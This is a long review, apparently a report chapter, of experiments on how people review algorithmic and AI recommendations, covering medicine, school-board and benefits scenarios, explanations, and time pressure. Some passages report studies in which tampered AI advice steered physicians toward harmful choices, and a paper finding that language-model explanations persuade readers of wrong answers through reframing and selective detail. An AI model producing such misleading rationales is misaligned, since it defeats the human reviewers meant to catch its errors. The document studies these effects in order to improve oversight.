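In the first experiment, the evidence against the labels was weaker than it sounds. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would differ by ten percentage points or more about half the time by chance alone, so even a physician who kept a careful tally could easily have seen a difference that wasn't there. The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, could see about 13 of those 19 recover anyway, and still rated the drug moderately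 effective.

That second mistake may have little to do with AI. No group of physicians worked without labels, and people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover on their own. The labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but not why physicians believed the drug worked at all. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in an experiment that did not present the labels as AI-generated.

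Vinas and colleagues also accept a more charitable reading of the physicians. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. But Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug, at least, should have reflected the recoveries they saw. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession, and they were probably less motivated to keep count than a doctor with real patients.

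### Advice designed to mislead

In a preprint posted on medRxiv in 2026, researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill neurological patients, along with AI advice. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time when they had not. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, according to the physician Hudes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

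Hudes mentions no group that worked without advice. Good advice may prevent some harmful decisions, so physicians working alone might have made them more than 2.0% of the time, and the damage from the steered advice would then be smaller than 47 points. The experiment also tests something close to sabotage, since someone had tampered with the system, and ordinary mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

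Training does not seem to solve the problem by itself. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with access to an error-free version. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

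Wrong recommendations reduce accuracy much more in some studies than in others. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and the doctors' confidence rose. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, also from 2021, clinicians choosing antidepressants were correct 35.7% of the time with no recommendation and 29.9% of the time with a wrong one.

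Experiments that use deliberately wrong advice don't measure how often reviewers should follow a real system. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, first alone and then with AI. They initially disagreed with the system in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted its answer in 395 of those, or 79.2%. They were usually right to accept it, as 95.9% of the accepted answers were correct. When they rejected the system's answer, they were right only 31.7% of the time. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

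Clinicians still gave up some right answers when the system was wrong. The published counts imply that this happened in 13 of the 41 to 46 assessments where the clinician was initially right and the system was wrong, or about 30%. The harm was small for the patients as a whole, but a good reviewer would have avoided some of it.

### Does the computer matter, or just the advice?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to a computer more than they would to a human expert. None of the medical experiments above tested this.

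Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

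| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two studies could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. In all three studies, most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether a person or the algorithm had produced the score.

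The timing of the third study probably affected its results. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account and had wrongly accused families of fraud. A third of the civil servants named this case when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, there was no significant difference between the two kinds of advice.

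These results are good evidence that people don't automatically obey computers, but they don't show that people catch errors, because the task has no right answer. If the score really was 95% accurate, many of the participants who ignored it may have dismissed the wrong teacher.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person being assessed. In the second and third studies, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second study, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name, and 8.6% when the teacher had the Dutch name.

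This result is suggestive but fragile. It is significant at the usual threshold only with a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and not among participants who had shown that they read the task properly. The algorithm also did not widen the gap between the two names. The gap was about 1 point for people who thought the score came from an algorithm and nearly 7 points for those who thought it came from consultants, although that difference could also be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point to a similar pattern in American experiments by Green and Chen, where people followed a risk score more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

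The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. Of the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.3% when the teacher had a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also consider the possibility that people take care to look unprejudiced when they answer a survey from a panel with links to the government. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

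### When reviewers change a lot and improve nothing

Reviewers can also intervene too much. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, about half of them students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. They chose the source, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. In one group, the estimate automatically became the final prediction. In the other group, participants could adjust it first, and accurate predictions earned them more money.

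People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its estimate, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. When they could change it, they also felt more confident in the result, but their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when they couldn't.

These participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they were slightly less likely to change the worst ones, those at least 26 percentiles off, than the better ones (60% against 64%). When they did change the worst estimates, they made smaller changes. An agency with a similar override rate might conclude that its reviewers were thorough even if they were no more likely to correct the worst estimates.

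Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to serve as an "emergency brake". They did fail, but it is unclear how they could have succeeded, since they had the same nine facts as the model and no feedback. If the model was off by 26 percentiles, the student had probably done much better or worse than anyone would have guessed from those facts. So the experiment is stronger evidence that reviewers add noise when they have no extra information than it is that they fail to use what they know.

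Participants showed a small sign of greater deference to the model. In the full paper, they adjusted the model's estimates and the human ones equally often, but moved the model's by about 10.5 percentiles and the human ones by about 11.4. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, says more loosely that participants were less likely to adjust algorithmic estimates.

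### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from what researchers compare the algorithm's advice with. Suppose 5% of people would dismiss a good teacher without advice, 40% would do so on bad advice from an algorithm, and 40% would do so on the same advice from a consultant. A researcher who compares the algorithm with no advice correctly finds an effect of 35 percentage points, and one who compares it with the consultant correctly finds no effect. An agency deciding whether to replace a human adviser with software should care about the comparison with the consultant, but the teacher who loses her job has more reason to care about the comparison with no advice.

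The experiments also differed greatly in how much effort it took to find the contrary evidence. The Dutch participants could read it in seconds, right beside the score. The medical participants had to detect a faint murmur in a recording or keep track of recoveries over 60 patients. The results roughly fit the cost model, which predicts that people check when checking takes little effort. A benefits file is somewhere in between, since the tenancy agreement is easy to understand but six pages away.

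Some real systems make agreement even easier than these tasks did. RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, officials see its assessment first and then click one of two buttons to validate or modify it, without having to record a view of their own.

The advertised accuracy of the systems can't explain much of the difference, because the Dutch participants read that the score was 95% accurate and those who listened to heart sounds read 96%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that experience matters more. Pilots and hospital staff have worked with reliable automation for years, while most of the Dutch participants had never knowingly dealt with a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to good systems. They could not test this because each of their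 participants made only one decision.

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when wrong AI advice came with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell. In the ear study, the benefit of seniority was uneven. Professors accepted the system's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. When reviewers rejected it, professors and senior residents were right a little under half the time, and junior residents in only 8 of 48 cases. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians did no better than laypeople had, but they had deliberately invented the disease so that no physician would know anything about it. Expertise probably helps most when it gives the reviewer independent grounds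 for an answer.

### From the laboratory to the office

An experiment with random assignment can establish that a recommendation changed people's decisions, but the catch rate it produces does not carry over to other work. For example, the 58% catch rate in the heart-sound experiment does not mean that benefits officers catch 58% of wrong fraud scores.

Researchers plant far more errors than most offices would tolerate. In the heart-sound study, half of the recommendations were wrong. An officer whose system is wrong in 4% of files has much less reason to stay alert, and might catch a smaller share of the errors, even if fewer get past her in total.

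Reviewers could catch more errors in an experiment than they would at work, or fewer. People who know they are in a study may check more carefully than usual, and Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and competing demands to make oversight harder in a clinic. But at work a clinician can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and the officer can phone the claimant. Most experiments rule out these checks to keep conditions equal, which removes some of the best ways to catch an error.

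Laboratory experiments also leave out most of the working conditions Lipsky described. A participant who decides on three fictitious teachers has no targets, no supervisor and no habits from earlier cases. Most of the Dutch civil servants readily overruled the algorithm in the survey, but tax officials' manual checks of flagged applications had not prevented the childcare benefits scandal a few years earlier.

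## Experiments with explanations: whether seeing the reasons improves review

Most participants in the experiments above saw only the system's answer, such as "abnormal" or a score out of ten. They might have caught more of its mistakes if they had known the reasons for its answers. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same recommendations and varying only the explanation. The useful comparison is with people who saw the recommendation alone, because people who worked without any system had neither the recommendation nor the explanation.

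### What each kind of explanation lets a reviewer check

For the eleventh file in the benefits office, the officer could get any of these:

| Form | What she might see | What she can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Address mismatch: +30 points. Fall in income: +25 points | Whether both facts are true and deserve that much weight |
| Highlighted evidence | The old address and the March payslip, marked in yellow | Whether those documents support the suspicion |
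| Confidence score | "72% likely to be correct" | Which files deserve more of her time |
| Written rationale | A paragraph arguing that the two changes point to fraud | Whether each step of the argument fits the file |

Feature weights show how far each fact pushed the score up or down. In a simple model the weights are the whole calculation, but for a complicated one a second program has to estimate them. Highlighting marks the passages that most influenced the result, and on an image it is usually a coloured heatmap. Neither kind of explanation includes a document that the system never used, though an officer who thinks about what is missing might look for it.

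A confidence score helps the officer divide her time among cases, provided that about 72 of every 100 recommendations marked 72% turn out to be right. It contains no information about the claimant.

Written rationales now mostly come from large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Sarkar (2024) argues that these texts are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. For example, a system might flag the claimant because of her postcode and then write a sensible paragraph about her income. The officer could still test the paragraph as an argument, but may learn nothing from it about where the system went wrong.

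### The apartment with three bathrooms

In an early test of feature weights, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and published their hypotheses in advance.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had help from a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed dollar amounts and added up the results, and the rest had no model. Some of the people with the model saw those dollar amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. One version of the model used two facts and the other used eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions made the same predictions for nearly all of them.

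The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so its bathrooms added $1.05 million to the predicted price. Participants who saw the weights had the $350,000 figure on their screens.

Participants who saw the model's weights did worse than those who saw only its prediction. On the three-bathroom apartment, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price, and people with no model gave lower estimates than either group. The other odd apartment had a real sale price, and the estimates of participants who saw the weights were further from it. A second experiment with 750 people and cheaper housing gave much the same results.

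Participants who saw the two-fact model's weights were the best at guessing what it would predict for a new apartment. They would have passed a regulator's test of whether they understood the system, even though they were worse at catching its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights practically disappeared. So the dollar amounts had probably distracted people from the strange ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

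That is encouraging, but the extra line warned participants that the case was unusual, and noticing this is the hardest part of a reviewer's job. A benefits system can give such a warning only if its designers know roughly what unusual files look like. The participants were also laypeople paid a flat fee, and the evidence on mistakes comes from two apartments. On the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, participants would on average have done better to accept the model's price unchanged.

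### How agreement can pass for improvement

Some earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this happened only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two working together. In those cases, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

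Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Without explanations, reviewers accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so they are right on 72 + 5 = 77 cases. Explanations then raise both acceptance rates by 10 points. Reviewers are now right on 81 + 4 = 85 cases, even though they catch only four of the system's ten errors instead of five. If the system had been right on only 50 of the 100 cases, the same acceptance rates would have made reviewers right on 65 cases both with and without explanations.

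Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants. Across three sets of tasks, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Jabbour and colleagues reported in 2023 that clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased model's output, and that explanations did not restore their accuracy.

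This makes some positive results hard to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers only cases in which the advice was correct, so a reviewer who accepted the advice without question could get the same score as one who checked it carefully.

When researchers separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, the explanation often adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The surgeons also went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could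 account for some of the improvement.

The same review rated only eight studies as at low risk of bias. One of them, with 118 non-experts, found that a particular kind of explanation scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. An explanation could score well on all three and still lead reviewers to accept bad advice.

### Fluent paragraphs

Language models make it easy to attach a persuasive paragraph to any recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how such paragraphs affected the decisions of 320 online participants. Each participant judged 20 people from a table of facts, deciding either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o predicted the answer and was right about two thirds of the time for students' results and about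 three quarters of the time for adults' earnings. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found six years earlier. Accuracy did not fall as the text became more persuasive, contrary to Marusich and colleagues' prediction. In exploratory analyses, though, the more persuasive versions seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

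Explanations could lead reviewers to accept more wrong recommendations even though the experiment found no effect on accuracy. If a system is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike by five percentage points, accuracy rises by only two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models can also convince human readers of a wrong answer. Models that had to explain one often reframed the question or presented selective details. The readers' ratings agreed poorly with one another, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain. But selective detail would hurt the claimant in the eleventh file if the paragraph left out her tenancy agreement.

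Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing them one at a time. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles in which a pattern of shapes has a missing piece. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written rationale or a heatmap, and could change their answer at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though they were not right more often.

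In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People who read rationales rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time. People who saw the AI's probability for each option did so 37.5% of the time. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The rationales and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Showing probabilities is promising, but this experiment doesn't establish that it works better than showing rationales.

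### What 228 evaluators agreed with

Harvard Business School researcher Jacqueline Lane and her colleagues studied the question in a real competition rather than an online survey (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*). Working with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, they recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to screen 48 entries to a health equity challenge and decide whether each was good enough for the next round. The screeners worked without AI help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

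Screeners who had the AI's help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended failure on objective grounds, meaning facts a screener could look up. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

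These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which could have been wrong. The main result in the team's second paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), also measures agreement. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to align with its recommendations than those who worked alone, who sometimes agreed with the recommendations without having seen them.

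In the second paper, both AI groups made better decisions than the people who worked alone, but screeners with rationales did no better than screeners with bare recommendations, even though they complied more. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version in which decisions were compared with the verdicts of an independent expert panel. There, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales led screeners to reject more entries that the panel would have kept. The two accounts differ on whether people with rationales did better than people working alone, but in both, adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions.

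An expert panel is a reasonable benchmark, but not a definitive one. Nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have improved anyone's health, and on subjective criteria the panel's view is still an opinion, though a well-informed one.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse movements. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failure on objective grounds overrode it more often, especially when they were given a rationale. Lane and colleagues mention two possible explanations. Engaging with the reasons may have made screeners more critical, or those who already disagreed may have been looking for evidence to support their view.

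### A line through a maze

Explanations have a poor record so far, but there is good evidence that they can improve review. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), found that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when explanations make checking take less effort than doing the task, as the cost-of-checking model predicts.

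A maze shows the difference. Suppose it takes a minute to solve, and a system claims that the answer is exit B. If the system draws its route as a line, a reviewer can follow it in five seconds and reject the answer if the line crosses a wall. If it instead writes, "The route heads north, passes the central block, avoids two dead ends on the eastern side and arrives at exit B," the reviewer has to find each turn herself. That takes about as long as solving the maze, and the explanation would sound just as plausible if a wall blocked the route. She will probably either solve the maze herself or accept the system's answer without checking it.

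In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos gives a similar account of an older experiment. People could check an AI's work on a reading task by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, so she was not surprised that people simply accepted the AI's decision.

This helps to explain why the rationales in the MIT Solve experiment had more influence on subjective criteria. A screener can check whether an entry contains a budget, but has nothing to check when a rationale calls the idea uninspiring.

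Written rationales can pass this test too. Cohen and colleagues ran a third experiment with 80 people, using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
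| Answer and expert's rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's rationales accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. They were also the only group to score above the 60% they would have got by always agreeing. This result is very different from the one for the visual puzzles, plausibly because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it in a few lines of text. A reader can compare each step of the rationale with those lines, but has to turn a verbal description of a pattern back into shapes before checking it.

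That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' rationales were also in words and helped much less. Each group again had only 20 people, and the published test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors are identical to the last digit, so one of them may be a copying mistake. The 24-point gap in accuracy is large enough that the main finding probably holds despite these problems. Even so, the best group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

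*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports a favourable result, from an experiment in which non-experts worked with an AI's quality scores. With explanations, they overruled 79.1% of the wrong predictions, compared with 65.8% without. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (95.2% against 92.9%). If explanations only made people more likely to agree with the AI, they should have overruled fewer of the wrong predictions.

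### When the reasons help

Even when a check is easy, reviewers have to know that there is something to check. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the price of a bathroom could have multiplied it by three in seconds, but they still did worse until something drew their attention to the odd layout.

The result of the check also has to bear on the decision. An unbroken line through a maze proves that exit B is right, but confirming the mismatched address proves little about fraud. The tenancy agreement would be more useful because it can be enough to dispel the suspicion about the address. A system could highlight the agreement if it had access to it, but not if it used only the tax register and the claim form, however well its designers explained the system.

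Reasons can also prompt the wrong objections. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of words relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A reviewer who sees gender among the reasons learns that the system may be unfair in general, but still doesn't know whether it is wrong about this person.

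Telling reviewers directly about bias might work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions with 48 participants, claims a benefit in its title, but the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number generator. The study therefore tests how people react to information about bias, not whether a real system could supply it accurately.

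Finally, explanations can only help reviewers who choose to read them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, with an AI predicting which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, and participants avoided explanations less when these appeared purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics. In a secondary experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions by complementing what they already knew. Officers might therefore leave an explanation unopened even if it is quick to check and bears directly on the case.

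## Studies of workload: what less time per case does to scrutiny

A benefits officer might also leave an explanation unopened because she has forty more files to review. Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary office records whether a heavy caseload causes careless review, because busy offices may have newer staff or harder cases, and a manager may give an officer extra files because she skims. The cleanest evidence comes from an office that cut the time per case by rule, though the work involved no AI recommendations.

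### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

The US Patent and Trademark Office receives between 300,000 and 500,000 applications a year, which makes it one of the larger examples of mass adjudication. An examiner reads each application, searches for *prior art* (earlier patents and publications), and decides whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. This takes nineteen hours on average, including correspondence with the applicant. The office sets the expected hours by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%.

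In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications that reached a final decision by July 2012. They published the article in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2017.

| Pay grade | Expected hours (compound tools, a simple field) | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
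|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 11 | 15.3 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 12 | 13.8 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 | 12.0 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 11.0 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 14 | 10.2 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications. The same examiner had about half as much time per application at grade 14 as at grade 7, and had a grant rate 9 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on the method.

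By law, a patent examiner must grant an application unless they can state a reason to reject it, so an examiner who runs out of time to find one approves the patent.

Examiners with less time cut back most on the most laborious checks. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. Between grades 7 and 14, the share of examiners' rejections that were for obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of about 45%. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. But they did not make fewer rejections for uselessness or unpatentable subject matter, which require no search. The cost-of-checking model predicts this pattern, because the checks that take the most effort are the first to stop being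 worthwhile.

These drops look small beside the rise in grants, perhaps because the data show only whether an application received an obviousness rejection, not how strong the rejection was. A hurried examiner could still write a rejection, but a weaker one that the applicant's lawyer can overcome more easily.

### Why time is a good explanation, and where it falls short

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself at other grades, so the result can't simply mean that the office promotes lenient people. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical unit, so senior examiners shouldn't get stronger ones. To test this, they checked whether promotion changed the share of applications from large organisations, which an examiner can't influence. The share barely changed from grade 11 onwards but rose by about 4 percentage points between grades 7 and 11, so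 the comparison is less reliable for the most junior staff.

Experience doesn't explain the pattern well either. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down among examiners who stayed at the same grade. After nine or more years at grade 14, examiners granted about 7 points fewer applications than when they arrived. If examiners became more lenient with experience, the rate would have kept rising. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners get raises within a grade too, without losing any time per case.

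The most serious rival explanation is reduced supervision. The last two promotions in the table cut the examiner's hours but also let her sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval. After allowing for experience, these two steps account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points but less than a fifth of the hours lost. Each hour may matter more when few are left, but examiners may also grant more readily when they no longer need a senior colleague's approval.

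Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which didn't formally change supervision, and that examiners who were slacking would have had no particular reason to cut back on obviousness. These are good points, though supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight before the rules did. Lost time probably explains a substantial part of the 19-point rise, but it may not explain all of it.

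It is also harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly, and look for indirect signs of quality, such as whether owners later paid to keep their patents in force. Owners renewed fewer of the patents granted by examiners at higher grades, as one would expect if the extra patents were weak.

That effect is oddly large, however. By their estimate, the overall grant rate would be about 54% if every examiner had grade-7 hours. An increase of 19 points would make the extra patents about a quarter of all grants at grade 14. Even if owners abandoned every one of them, renewals should fall by no more than about 26 points, but the estimated drop at eight years is 42 points. Something else must have contributed, so the renewals are weaker evidence of bad decisions than they first appear.

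The default also matters in other kinds of review. A benefits officer who runs out of time signs the system's proposal, whatever it is. If the patent result carries over, a heavier caseload would make her suspend more honest claimants with high scores and pass more fraudsters with low ones. Her decisions would not become more lenient or harsher overall, which could make the problem harder to notice.

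### Time pressure with a recommendation on the screen

A hurried reviewer who is given an automated recommendation may skip either the evidence or the recommendation. If the evidence takes longer to check, she may skip it and follow the system. But if she can judge the case at a glance, she may ignore the system because reading its output takes extra time.

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues, which found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, which found that they relied on it less when time was critical. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the task or context.

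Their own test is the tumour-cell experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. The 28 experts judged 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Working alone, the experts missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they missed by 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Experts who used the AI under the countdown were therefore slightly more accurate on average than experts who worked alone with no countdown, which is a fair argument for giving busy people a decent system.

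Rosbach and colleagues also counted *negative consultations*, in which a wrong recommendation replaces a correct first judgement. They called an estimate of the share of tumour cells correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25%. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the AI's estimate is 15%, and an expert estimates 35% alone but 20% with the AI's help. That counts as a negative consultation, but a final estimate of 26% would not, even though it would be a move of 9 points in the wrong direction.

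The countdown did not make negative consultations more common. There were 19 among the 280 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, both with the countdown and without it.

This 7% is a share of all 280 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. It is not the share of the AI's errors that experts accepted. If, for example, the expert was initially right and the AI wrong in 95 of the 280 cases, the 19 negative consultations would be 20% of the cases where one could have happened.

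Some of the 38 might also have happened without the AI. An expert who says 27% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

Among the negative consultations, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, which also suggests greater reliance under pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

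There is stronger evidence for the other result, that experts relied more on the AI under the countdown. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its answer, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. The shift may have been sensible, since the experts' own estimates got worse when they hurried and the AI's did not. A 2025 paper by the same team reported the first results of this experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

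A ten-second countdown also differs from pathologists' usual workload. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressed because they have many cases, rather than a time limit on each one. A pathologist with a long list can spend a few extra minutes on a worrying sample and make up the time on other cases, but the countdown prevented this.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, used more realistic deadlines, giving 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded the developers' screens, then estimated how many steps each person would have needed without the tools. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the AI saved, so someone who took 10 steps instead of an estimated 16 would score 0.375. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308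 with four.

The developers with one hour also seemed to keep more of the AI's code (15% against 5%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of how hard they had to think differed little between the groups, so an office may not detect overload by asking its staff.

However, Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to test their score, not the effect of time. They took it as already known that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so they treated the higher score under time pressure as a sign that their measure worked. If the two groups had scored the same, the researchers might well have blamed the measure. Using an AI to write code also differs from reviewing its recommendation, though developers who offloaded more to the AI generally remembered less about how their own programs worked, except for some who used it to learn.

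### A software company that doubled its output

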